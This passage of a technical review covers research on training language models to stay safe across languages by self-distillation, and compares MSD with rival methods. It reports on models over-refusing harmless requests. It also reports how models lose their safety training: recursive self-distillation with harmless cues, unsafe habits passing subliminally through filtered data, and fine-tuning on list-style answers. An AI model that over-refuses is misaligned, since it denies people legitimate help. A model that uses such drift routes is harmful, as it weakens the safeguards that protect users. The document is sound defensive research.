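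Neither LoRA nor the students' small size seems to be the cause. When the team trained all of Gemma's weights, the unsafe rate was still 19.8%. Training on all the answers also raised the rate from 3.17% to 11.6% in Llama 2 13B, from 4.76% to 11.6% in Gemma 3 12B, and from 6.86% to 7.71% in Qwen3 14B.

### Why the students became less safe

The team suggests three possible causes, which could act together: the boundary answers, flaws copied from o1-mini, and catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier abilities.

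The filtering experiment shows that the choice of answers matters a great deal. When trained only on simple refusals, Llama had an unsafe rate about half the lowest rate in the four runs on all the answers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But besides the boundary answers, the filter also removed the 9.7% that fit neither group, some of which were unsafe, and it cut the training data by 43% overall. It also changed the mix of prompts by removing most of those that usually draw a discussion. Training on a random sample of the same size would show whether the amount of data mattered. A run that left out only the 9.7% would show how much harm those answers did.

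The case that boundary answers were to blame rests partly on *What is in Your Safe Data?*, but in that paper He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked instead for harmless examples in ordinary instruction data that make a model less safe. After training on 100 examples chosen for their similarity to harmful ones, Llama 2 7B complied with 71% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths problems. Just rewriting the answers in the random examples as lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%.

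These were not careful answers to harmful prompts, and the method treated refusals that explain their reasons as examples of safe behaviour. The work is better evidence against training on lists than against training on nuanced answers. The o1-mini experiment cannot separate the two, because its sorting instructions counted lists and bullet points as signs of a boundary answer. The effect may depend on how an answer begins. A student model trained on many answers with "1." where a refusal would start may become less likely to refuse, as He, Xia and Henderson also conjecture.

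One of the team's examples shows how copying a boundary answer might go wrong. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini gave an answer that included the motorways and the fall in unemployment but described them as inseparable from a genocidal regime. The trained Gemma instead listed themes that had appealed to Germans, including anti-Semitism. Its answer kept the balanced form but lost much of the judgement. This one example is not enough to show that the other failures arose in the same way.

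There is less evidence that the students copied and amplified o1-mini's flaws. The team cites o1-mini's 3.1% unsafe rate and earlier research on gender bias and deliberately poisoned data, but did not test the idea separately. A student can also become less safe when its training data contains no harmful requests. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B on ordinary instructions, with the larger Gemma 2 9B as its teacher. The student's rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 16.04% to 51.36%.

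The rate rose only to 19.18% when the training text left out the special markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's. Budathoki and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the markers in the student's training text. But when only the student's text had them, the rate was 18.33%, so the large increase required markers on both sides. Gemma 2 2B seems to lose its safety training easily, which may be why it did worst with o1-mini's answers.

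All three students scored lower on maths after training, and removing the boundary answers barely changed the drop, which fits catastrophic forgetting. If general forgetting were also the main reason for the unsafe answers, the filtered students should have become less safe too, but two of the three became safer than before training. Perhaps all the students forgot some of their earlier safety training and training on the simple refusals restored it, but the experiment did not measure that. Adding ordinary questions and answers to the training data would be a sensible way to try to protect the maths scores.

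### What may change when the model copies itself

The o1-mini experiment used an outside model as the teacher. Its results may not carry over to self-distillation, because training a model on its own wording should change it less than training it on another model's.

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. Let *p* be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, and *α* the share of its answers that pass the filter. Let *p⁺* be the distribution of the answers that pass. For any other source of passing answers *r*,

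*D_KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + D_KL(r ‖ p⁺)*

The first term is the same for every source. It is about 0.11 if 90% of the model's answers pass the filter and 2.3 if 10% do. The second term is zero only when the training answers have the same distribution as the model's own filtered answers. An outside teacher therefore increases the change that training requires. An instruction to refuse also increases it, though usually it should do so by less. The formula measures how far the training data is from the model's usual answers, not whether the resulting model will be safe.

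Experiments on reasoning models mostly support the argument, though none of the experiments were multilingual. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained five models on answers from an outside teacher and, separately, on the models' own filtered answers, with prompts from the same collection. On average, the harmful-answer rate fell from 54.1% to 41.3% with the outside teacher's answers and to 17.2% with the models' own. For Qwen3 8B, the outside teacher's answers raised the rate from 27.3% to 34.0%. However, training on the models' own answers also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.7% to 9.9%, compared with 1.6% for the outside teacher.

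That comparison also varied the instructions, since only the models' own answers came with an instruction to refuse. Lee and colleagues kept the instruction the same and swapped the answers of two models of similar size, Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B. Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after training on DeepSeek's answers, but only from 64.87% to 64.39% after training on its own. Self-distillation might therefore avoid much of the maths loss in the o1-mini experiment. If developers already have good outside answers, they could first have the student model rewrite them in its own words. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) uses this approach to reduce forgetting.

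Self-distillation can still make a model less safe. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, took 20 harmful prompts that Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B handled safely. They added a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", to the teacher's prompt and trained the student to match the teacher. After each update, the student became the new teacher. Compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench eventually rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. With the cue "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.

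The methods in the earlier sections keep the teacher fixed and give it a cue that favours safety, so they should be less prone to this drift. Developers who repeat the process with the new model as teacher should run the safety filter again each time, though even that may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues searched for harmless prompts likely to cause the same problem, and training on those alone raised Qwen's compliance to 83%, even though a safety filter would have had little to remove. Randomly generated harmless prompts did not have this effect.

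Other experiments show that a student trained on clean text can still be unsafe. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students picked up unsafe habits from an unsafe teacher through filtered data. In one setting, the unsafe behaviour became 34.3 percentage points more common, though results varied widely between runs. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) warns that the risk is a particular concern when teacher and student share a base architecture, as they always do in self-distillation. A teacher that is an unaltered copy of the student has no new habits to pass on, but a modified copy might.

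### The cost of keeping only short refusals

The o1-mini experiment is not enough reason to train on simple refusals alone, because the team did not report how often the filtered students refused harmless requests. Some of the improvement could come from students that refuse too much.

Lee and colleagues found severe over-refusal with another method, DirectRefusal, which trains a reasoning model to refuse harmful prompts at once, with a fixed line in place of its reasoning. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are safe questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 5.2% to 83.6% for Qwen3 0.6B and from 0.4% to 37.6% for Qwen3 8B. When Qwen3 8B was trained instead on its own reasoned refusals and ordinary answers, it refused 1.2%. The methods used different data, so the short refusals may not be the only cause of the difference.

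A closer test is to remove the reasoning from a model's own refusals. This worsened the safety score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B from 19.1% to 33.7% (lower is safer), but slightly improved Qwen3 0.6B's, from 29.6% to 27.0%.

Short refusals are also the wrong answer to some XSafety prompts, such as those about mental health. If the filter removes the fuller replies to these prompts, the student model is never trained on such replies in the target language and may learn to refuse to help distressed users.

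Developers would do better to apply the last filter only to clearly harmful prompts. For those, they can keep refusals that decline in the first sentence and give a brief reason, and ask the teacher to rewrite answers that hide the refusal in a long discussion. They should also keep full answers to harmless requests, as well as careful answers to borderline requests and distressed users once a reviewer has checked them. They can then train one student with the remaining boundary answers and one without, and compare how often each gives unsafe answers and refuses harmless requests in every language.

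## Training the student on the teacher's token probabilities

Fixed answers are easy to filter, but they leave out most of the information in the teacher's token probabilities. In Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD), Qin and colleagues train the student on those probabilities, so the method requires paired prompts but no answers from people or other models.

### On-policy self-distillation before MSD

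MSD adapts a technique that two groups published in January 2026. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied it to maths. The student is given only a problem and generates an attempt. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, is also given a worked solution. It generates no text, but computes its own next-token probabilities at every point in the student's attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Qwen3 1.7B's average score on three maths competitions rose from 37.1% to 43.4% at its best point in training, while ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered it to 35.8%.

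In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's answer to each request and asked it to respond in its own way. They first checked that this made it a good teacher. Qwen2.5 7B chose the right software tool for 42% of requests on its own and for 100% when given the expert's answer. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model (KL divergence of 0.68) than a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers did (1.26). This fits Lee and colleagues' argument that a model has to change less to learn from its own answers than from someone else's.

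*Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* uses English to give the teacher an advantage. The student sees a maths problem in one of 17 African languages, and the teacher also sees the problem and its solution in English. The method, COPSD, raised the share of problems that Qwen3 1.7B solved at least once in 12 tries from 9.11% to 15.53%. The gains were smaller for the 4B model (19.20% to 20.61%) and the 8B model (19.41% to 23.55%). Some of the improvement may come from better formatting, because scores during training rose along with the share of answers in the required format.

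Harmful prompts have no worked solutions, so MSD gives the teacher only the English prompt and an instruction to reason in English before answering in the target language.

### One training step

For each prompt, on-policy MSD works like this:

1. The student receives the prompt in the target language and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the same prompt, its English version and the instruction, followed by the student's answer.
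3. At every token of the answer, both models give a probability to each possible next token.
4. A loss measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.
5. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss and leaves the teacher's weights alone.

Off-policy MSD differs only in the first step, where the teacher writes the answer. In the on-policy version, the teacher never writes any reasoning, so the instruction can only work by changing the probabilities the teacher gives to the student's text. If the student starts answering in Swahili straight away, the teacher will presumably favour English reasoning there, and the student may learn to reason before answering.

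The loss for an answer *y* with *T* tokens is

*L = (1/T) Σₜ D_KL( p_S(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_T(· | x, x_en, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )*

Here *p_S* is the student, *p_T* is the teacher, *x* is the prompt in the target language, *x_en* is the English prompt and *c* is the instruction. Training averages this loss over all prompts and languages.

### Which way to measure the difference

KL divergence gives different results depending on which model comes first. MSD puts the student first, which makes it the reverse KL divergence. At one point in the answer, with *v* running over all possible tokens, it is

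*D_KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σ_v p_S(v) log [ p_S(v) / p_T(v) ]*

The reverse KL divergence is large when the student gives substantial probability to a token that is very unlikely under the teacher. The forward KL divergence swaps the two models, so it is large when the student gives very little probability to a token that is likely under the teacher.

This matters for refusals. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to start a refusal in either of two ways and almost never complies. One student nearly always starts with the first, while another uses both but complies a fifth of the time.

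| | First refusal | Second refusal | Compliance | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% | | |
| Repetitive student | 98.0% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Varied but unsafe student | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.21 |

The reverse divergence penalises the unsafe student more than the repetitive one, and the forward divergence does the opposite. The reverse divergence makes more sense for safety, although it could also make refusals monotonous.

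Qin and colleagues also got their best results with reverse KL. With on-policy training, Qwen3 8B failed on 10.04% of MultiJail prompts with reverse KL, 12.79% with forward KL, and 10.85% with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two. LLaMA 3 8B's rates were 2.03%, 2.67% and 2.38%, in the same order. Reverse KL was also best for both models on PKU-SafeRLHF.

In maths, forward KL has often done better. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3 1.7B on a competition where it scored 36.7% before this training. After 50 steps, it scored 43.9% with forward KL and 37.5% with reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best in practice. Perhaps a maths student benefits from learning several ways to continue, while a safety student mainly has to stop giving probability to a few bad openings. Developers who add many harmless prompts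 to the training data should therefore test both.

### Giving some tokens more weight

The loss above weights every token equally, though a few words usually decide whether an answer is a refusal. Qin and colleagues therefore added Dual-Perspective Safety Weighting (DPSW), which weights each token by the teacher's confidence and by how unlikely the student is to produce the same token.

The teacher's part of the weight uses entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. DPSW takes the teacher's *K* most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities *q₁ … q_K* so that they add up to 1, and computes

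*w_T = 1 − ( −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ ) / log K*

Dividing by log *K* keeps *w_T* between 0 and 1. The weight is 0 when all *K* tokens are equally likely and 1 when the teacher assigns all the probability to one token.

The student's part depends on *y\**, the teacher's most likely token:

*w_S = 1 − p_S(y\*)*

The product *w = w_T · w_S* is large only when the teacher is confident and the student would probably write something else. DPSW then divides each weight by the average weight in the answer, which keeps the average at 1 while letting some tokens count more than others. Training treats the weights as constants, so it cannot reduce the loss by changing them.

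Take an answer with just two tokens and *K* = 4:

| | Teacher's four probabilities | Student's probability for the teacher's top token | *w_T* | *w_S* | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.88 |
| Second token | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The first token might be the start of a refusal, where the teacher gives one token a high probability and the student does not. At the second, several words would fit. After weighting, a given difference between the models counts about 15 times as much at the first token as at the second.

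DPSW improved the result in all 16 comparisons on the two safety tests. The table gives the failure rates on MultiJail.

| Model | Untrained | Off-policy, equal weights | Off-policy, DPSW | On-policy, equal weights | On-policy, DPSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.26% | 13.27% | 10.41% | 6.38% | 5.94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.68% | 11.25% | 9.90% | 11.09% | 10.04% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 22.03% | 9.95% | 8.86% | 4.99% | 2.48% |
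| LLaMA 3 8B | 21.21% | 4.55% | 2.92% | 3.33% | 2.03% |

Most of the improvement comes from the distillation itself. Even with equal weights, MSD beat the best rival method in 14 of the 16 comparisons. DPSW helped most with LLaMA 2, where it halved the remaining on-policy failures. DPSW adds less than a minute to each pass through the training data.

The number of teacher tokens, *K*, makes little difference. Values of 16, 32 and 64 all beat equal weights for both models tested. The main experiments use 32, which did best on three of the four tests, so the main results may be slightly inflated if the team chose *K* from those scores.

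### Does the weighting find the tokens that matter for safety?

The formula doesn't refer to safety. It gives a token a high weight whenever the teacher's prediction is confident and differs from the student's, even if the token is a comma or part of a greeting. To check whether safety-critical tokens get higher weights, Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the safety-critical passages in answers to 1,000 XSafety prompts without seeing the weights. Before normalisation, tokens in those passages had an average weight of 0.189 in Qwen3 8B, compared with 0.112 elsewhere. For LLaMA 3 8B, the averages were 0.182 and 0.117. In one answer to the jailed gambler who wants to borrow money, tokens in the refusal sentence had an average weight of 0.211, compared with 0.113 at the beginning of the next sentence.

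So DPSW does favour the right passages, though by a factor of less than two. The other tokens keep a good deal of weight.

Research on maths gives some reason to doubt both parts of the formula. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest differences between teacher and student often involved stylistic words rather than mathematical content. They capped the contribution of each possible token, and training became unstable without the cap. DPSW has no such cap, and its weighting will give more weight to the student's disagreement if the teacher is confident about a matter of style.

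Wang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *RP-OPSD*, argue that neither the teacher's confidence nor its raw disagreement with the student is a good guide to the important steps in multilingual reasoning. They compare two versions of the teacher instead. Both see the problem in English and the target language, but only one sees the English solution. If *q⁺* and *q⁻* are the probabilities with and without the solution, each token's score is

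*a = D_KL(q⁺ ‖ q⁻)*

A high score means that the solution changed the teacher's next-token prediction. Most of the distillation happens at high-scoring tokens. At the others, a second loss keeps the student close to the original model, which helps preserve its ability in the target language.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on only the highest-scoring 20% of tokens, it solved 26.0% of Swahili problems at least once in 12 tries. It solved 20.8% when trained on a random 20% of tokens and 15.6% when trained on the lowest-scoring 20%, compared with 13.2% before training and 29.6% with the full method. Weighting by the teacher's confidence was less useful. Averaged over 12 African languages, the 1.7B model scored 16.40% with confidence weighting, slightly below its 16.70% with COPSD's equal weights. The 4B model scored 22.68% with confidence weighting, slightly above its 21.63% with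 COPSD. With RP-OPSD, the 1.7B model scored 19.07% and the 4B model scored 26.83%.

These results are for maths, but on safety DPSW beat two other token-by-token schemes, AdaKD and ToDi. Qwen3 8B's failure rate on MultiJail was 12.18% with AdaKD and 10.87% with ToDi. AdaKD did worse than equal weights, so adapting the loss does not automatically help. A safety version of RP-OPSD would compare the teacher's probabilities with and without the English prompt, and concentrate training where English changes the model's response. This would target the cross-language gap more directly than DPSW does.

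### How much to tell the teacher

Qin and colleagues tried showing the teacher a finished refusal, just as it is shown a finished solution in maths. They also tried the English prompt alone, the instruction alone, and both together. All four versions used on-policy training with DPSW. The failure rates here are from PKU-SafeRLHF, the knowledge scores from MMMLU and the maths scores from MGSM.

| What the teacher also sees | Qwen3 8B failures | Qwen3 8B knowledge | LLaMA 3 8B failures | LLaMA 3 8B knowledge | LLaMA 3 8B maths |
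|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 22.08% | 64.65% | 15.82% | 48.17% | 56.04% |
| English prompt | 17.34% | 66.18% | 8.70% | 30.31% | 16.00% |
| Instruction to reason | 10.94% | 67.19% | 10.98% | 34.56% | 38.62% |
| Both | 7.62% | 66.76% | 1.78% | 48.16% | 58.11% |
| Finished refusal | 11.88% | 66.74% | 12.34% | 18.58% | 30.65% |

Replacing the English prompt and the instruction with the finished refusal left both models less safe. LLaMA 3's knowledge score also fell below the 25% that guessing would give, probably because the model was not answering in the expected format.

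The team suspects that a teacher given a finished refusal can predict it by copying, without inferring why the request is harmful, and that the student then has nothing general to learn. This is plausible but does not explain all the results. LLaMA 3 also lost much of its general ability when its teacher was given only the English prompt or only the instruction, neither of which contains a refusal to copy, and Qwen3 lost none of its general ability with the finished refusal. LLaMA 3 seems easy to damage, and since the team gives one score for each version, unstable training could account for some of the differences.

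Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, describe a related problem in maths. A teacher that has seen detailed information about the solution seldom expresses doubt, so the student learns not to either. The student improves quickly on familiar kinds of problems but does worse on new ones, where noticing a possible mistake would have helped. Kim and colleagues observed drops of up to 40%. The English version of a prompt reveals less about the solution than a finished answer does, which may be one reason it works better in MSD. A student that learned to refuse without hesitation might also handle borderline requests badly, but neither of these experiments measured that.

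The student can also learn to refer to information that is missing from its prompt. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, some students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although their prompts included no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely fixed this. That would be a bad fix for MSD because refusals often begin in those tokens. Filtering out such openings would be safer, but this is possible only when the teacher writes the answers in advance.

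Extra information helps only if the model can understand it. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3B model, but beat it by four points with a 7B model and by seven with a 14B one. Payoungkhamdee, Udsa and colleagues (2026), in *DuDi*, tried the same method on an even smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, in seven Southeast Asian languages. It averaged 3.6, compared with 8.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. There is no fixed minimum size, however, because Qwen3 1.7B gained more than the larger Qwen3 models in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Testing the teacher directly is more reliable than using a rule based on size.

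### Comparison with other teachers

Qin and colleagues also compared MSD with two standard kinds of on-policy distillation, training Qwen3 8B as the student on the same prompts for the same number of steps.

| Method | Teacher | MultiJail failures | PKU-SafeRLHF failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy self-distillation | Qwen3 8B with a safe reference answer | 12.93% | 13.68% |
| On-policy distillation | Qwen3 32B | 12.07% | 10.76% |
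| MSD, equal weights | Qwen3 8B with English prompt and instruction | 11.09% | 9.10% |
| MSD, DPSW | Qwen3 8B with English prompt and instruction | 10.04% | 7.62% |

The methods in the first and third rows both weight tokens equally, so the difference between their results mostly reflects the difference in the teacher's input. It is 1.84 points on MultiJail and 4.58 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and on both tests it is larger than the further gain from DPSW.

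The team does not describe giving Qwen3 32B the English prompt or the instruction that the 8B teacher received, so the larger model may have scored the Swahili answers without them. Its result therefore does not show that a small teacher is better than a large one. A 32B teacher given the same prompt and instruction would be a fairer comparison, and could well do better.

### Keeping the teacher fixed

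As the student improves, it might seem sensible to let the teacher improve too. Shenfeld and colleagues do this with a moving average. After each training step, the teacher's weights *θ_T* shift slightly towards the student's weights *θ_S*:

*θ_T ← (1 − α) θ_T + α θ_S*

With an update rate *α* of 0, the teacher never changes. After 100 steps, the original weights still make up about 37% of the teacher if *α* is 0.01, but less than 1% if *α* is 0.05.

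Qin and colleagues tried four rates with on-policy training of Qwen3 8B.

| Update rate | MultiJail failures | PKU-SafeRLHF failures | MMMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed) | 10.04% | 7.62% | 66.76% | 74.04% |
| 0.01 | 12.03% | 6.70% | 65.59% | 69.35% |
| 0.02 | 14.67% | 6.74% | 64.62% | 69.16% |
| 0.05 | 35.49% | 22.24% | 58.46% | 69.24% |

At the highest teacher update rate, the model failed more often on MultiJail than before any training (21.68%). The likely cause is a feedback loop in which the student picks up a flaw, the flaw enters the teacher, and the teacher then rewards it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that student models became less safe when each new student served as the next teacher. The slower rates did slightly better than a fixed teacher on PKU-SafeRLHF, but worse on the other three tests.

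A moving teacher does not always cause a collapse. RP-OPSD uses the student's current weights for the teacher at every step and still works well for maths. But it has a second loss that keeps the student close to a frozen copy of the original model, which MSD lacks. Zhao and colleagues also kept their teacher fixed, because it made training more stable. For safety, a fixed teacher is the better choice unless developers add a similar loss.

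### Off-policy or on-policy

On MultiJail, on-policy MSD was safer than off-policy MSD for three of the four models, and by a wide margin for Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 2. Results for Qwen3 were almost equal. On-policy training also preserved more of the general ability of the three models for which it was safer. For example, LLaMA 3's average maths score was 58.11% after on-policy training and 55.89% after off-policy training.

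This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' results. They had the same teacher generate all the answers in advance, then trained students on those answers, once by ordinary fine-tuning and once with a KL loss. Neither student learned to use software tools as well as the on-policy student did. The teacher's quality therefore doesn't fully explain the on-policy student's success, and being corrected on its own mistakes seems to have helped.

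On-policy training takes longer because the student has to write new answers as it learns. For Qwen3 8B, one pass through the data on a single GPU took 2.98 hours with on-policy training, 1.12 hours with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.55 hours with DPO. For LLaMA 3 8B, whose answers were shorter, the times were 2.10, 1.05 and 1.35 hours, respectively. On-policy training used only slightly more memory than DPO.

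The extra time seems worthwhile. When every method had 30 minutes of training, LLaMA 3 failed on 2.69% of MultiJail prompts after on-policy MSD, 12.28% after ordinary fine-tuning and 11.09% after DPO. Qwen3's rates were 10.96%, 18.27% and 20.49%. The 30 minutes doesn't include the time taken to produce the answers that the other two methods need.

Comparing the teacher and student on the full set of token probabilities is useful but not essential. Developers could save memory by comparing them only on the token the student wrote. When Zhao and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 4B, the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight tries fell from 84.1% to 82.1% on one maths competition and from 60.0% to 57.3% on another.

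After training with either version, the student still differs from the teacher. In the four training languages, MSD reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by 34% for LLaMA 3, from 0.235 to 0.156, and by 39% for Qwen3. Yet LLaMA 3's failure rate fell by about 90% across the ten test languages. A small part of the difference between teacher and student apparently accounts for most of the unsafe answers, which again suggests that a few tokens determine whether the model refuses.

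### When the teacher follows the student's mistakes

In on-policy training, the teacher predicts the next word of an answer that the student began. If that answer is going wrong, the most likely next word may be another mistake. *Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon et al., 2026) calls this teacher drift. The other version of the training largely avoids it.

One example is a Korean maths problem about a dodecagon, a shape with twelve sides. The student repeatedly writes that the shape has ten. The first two times, at tokens 36 and 180, the teacher predicts the digit that would correct the number to twelve. At token 314, the teacher predicts ten as well, even though its input includes the correct solution in English.

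To find where drift begins, Cho and colleagues compare the probabilities that the two models give to the tokens the student wrote:

*Cₜ = exp( (1/(t−1)) Σ_(s<t) log [ p_T(y_s) / p_S(y_s) ] )*

If *C* is 0.5, the teacher assigns the student's tokens half the probability that the student did, on a geometric average. As *C* approaches 1, the two models' probabilities for the answer become about equal on that average. In the paper's tests, *C* rose as answers grew longer, and it rose earlier in low-resource languages.

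Agreement alone doesn't prove the teacher is wrong, because the student might be right. So the team took problems that the student got wrong but the teacher could solve from scratch, and had the teacher continue from increasingly long pieces of the student's attempt. The teacher reached the correct answer less often as the pieces got longer.

Their remedy, TOPSD, cuts the student's attempt where *C* first stays above 0.9 for four tokens in a row. The teacher then finishes the problem from that point. If the teacher gets the right answer, the student trains on the part before the cut. Otherwise, TOPSD drops the attempt.

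On a hard maths test in ten languages, TOPSD raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 22.37% to 25.12%, while COPSD barely changed it (22.48%). In Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, COPSD lowered the 8B model's average from 7.56% to 5.51%, while TOPSD raised it to 8.98%. The gap was wider in Japanese, Korean and Thai, where COPSD averaged 22.31% and TOPSD 27.56%. Both parts of the remedy helped the 1.7B model, which scored 9.95% with COPSD. Cutting the attempts raised this to 10.76%, and checking the teacher raised it to 11.60%.

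Cho and colleagues tested drift only in maths. Qin and colleagues tested their teacher's safety on answers it wrote from the beginning, so they did not test whether it would still refuse halfway through a harmful answer written by the student. Neither study shows how much drift affects MSD.

Drift may matter less for safety than for maths. A refusal usually begins early, before many mistakes have built up, so the student should get a strong correction at the start. On MultiJail, on-policy MSD was also about as safe as the off-policy version, or safer, for every model, so any drift did not cancel out the advantages of on-policy training. DPSW also offers some protection, because *w_S* is small once the teacher predicts the same token as the student, and that token then contributes little to the loss.

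But drift can start early enough to affect safety training. In Cho and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 8B, the cut came on average 7% of the way through attempts of up to 2,048 tokens, or within about the first 143 tokens. The same model's answers in MSD averaged 458 tokens. DPSW would also make matters worse if the teacher continued a harmful answer in better Swahili than the student's. Its weight is high when the teacher is confident and the student is uncertain, so the student would learn to give harmful instructions more fluently.

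Developers can check for this before training by collecting harmful answers from the untrained student, cutting them off after 5, 20 and 100 tokens, and having the teacher continue each one. If the teacher returns to a refusal after 5 tokens but not after 100, they should train only on the early part of each answer. They may lose little by doing so, since Zhao and colleagues found no consistent benefit in maths from extending the student's attempts from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. They need to run the test separately in each target language, because a cutoff that works in Italian may come too late in Swahili.

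## Measuring how far safety carries over

Qin and colleagues trained four models on XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages on the 315 MultiJail prompts and 500 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD) with eleven other methods, using the same amount of data and the same range of settings for every method that involves training.

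The table gives average failure rates over the ten languages, counting both unsafe and invalid answers as failures. The "best rival" on each test is whichever of the eleven methods had the lowest rate.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Best rival | Off-policy MSD | On-policy MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | MultiJail | 20.26% | 12.38% (KTO) | 10.41% | 5.94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 19.70% | 12.10% (MPO) | 10.98% | 6.04% |
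| Qwen3 8B | MultiJail | 21.68% | 12.44% (MPO) | 9.90% | 10.04% |
| Qwen3 8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 22.08% | 9.08% (MPO) | 6.54% | 7.62% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | MultiJail | 22.03% | 11.18% (SDRRL) | 8.86% | 2.48% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 21.88% | 14.34% (SDRRL) | 9.96% | 3.90% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | MultiJail | 21.21% | 6.09% (rDPO) | 2.92% | 2.03% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 15.82% | 4.38% (MPO) | 1.22% | 1.78% |

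Both versions of MSD beat the best rival in every comparison. Two of the rivals, KTO and rDPO, are related to DPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and rDPO tolerates wrongly labelled pairs. MPO (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the best rival in half the rows, also uses pairs of safe and unsafe answers. It trains the model to prefer the safe answer as strongly in other languages as it does in English.

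The rival methods might do better with different training choices. In the MPO paper, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 5.98% of MultiJail prompts after MPO and 14.65% after DPO. Qin and colleagues found the reverse order on the slightly older LLaMA 3 8B, which failed on 11.84% after MPO and 8.44% after DPO. The two teams used different training prompts, and the MPO team also trained on Swahili. A method's rank evidently depends on such choices, so MSD's lead could be smaller with training data that suited MPO better.

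### Languages absent from the training data

Six of the ten test languages were not in the training data: Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. Averaging the MultiJail results separately for these six and for the other four shows how well on-policy MSD carried over to languages outside the training data.

| Model | Four training languages: untrained | After MSD | Six other languages: untrained | After MSD |
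|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.97% | 3.41% | 24.45% | 7.62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.73% | 2.22% | 26.98% | 15.24% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 23.33% | 2.62% | 21.16% | 2.38% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 9.68% | 1.27% | 28.89% | 2.54% |

In the two LLaMA models, failures fell by roughly nine-tenths in both groups. The most striking drop was for LLaMA 3 8B in Swahili, from 69.52% (219 prompts) to 4.13% (13 prompts). None of the rival methods got below 14.29%. With only 315 prompts, the true failure rate after training could be from about 2% to 7%, but that uncertainty is much smaller than the improvement.

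Safety carried over less well in Qwen3 8B. Swahili accounts for most of its remaining failures, but Javanese is also a problem. Its Javanese failures on MultiJail fell only from 62 prompts to 53, a change that could be due to chance, while its Javanese failure rate on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 18.00% to 3.20%. Native speakers translated MultiJail into Javanese, whereas GPT-4o translated the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, so the model may handle machine-translated Javanese better than Javanese written by people. The two sets also contain different requests, which could explain the difference instead.

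Safety can also carry over to new languages without self-distillation. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on refusals written by Gemma, safety improved nearly as much in languages outside the training set as in the training languages. However, their training data covered 44 languages, compared with only four for MSD.

### Unsafe answers and garbled answers

Qin and colleagues count an invalid answer as a failure, following a rule in the MPO paper that only a meaningful refusal counts as a successful defence. This keeps a model that writes gibberish from being scored as safe. But the failure rate then combines unsafe answers with invalid ones, as in the results for the Qwen models in Swahili.

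| Swahili, MultiJail | Total failures | Invalid | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, off-policy | 53.33% | 39.68% | 13.65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, on-policy | 33.33% | 27.62% | 5.71% |
| Qwen3 8B, off-policy | 63.81% | 57.14% | 6.67% |
| Qwen3 8B, on-policy | 67.62% | 60.95% | 6.67% |

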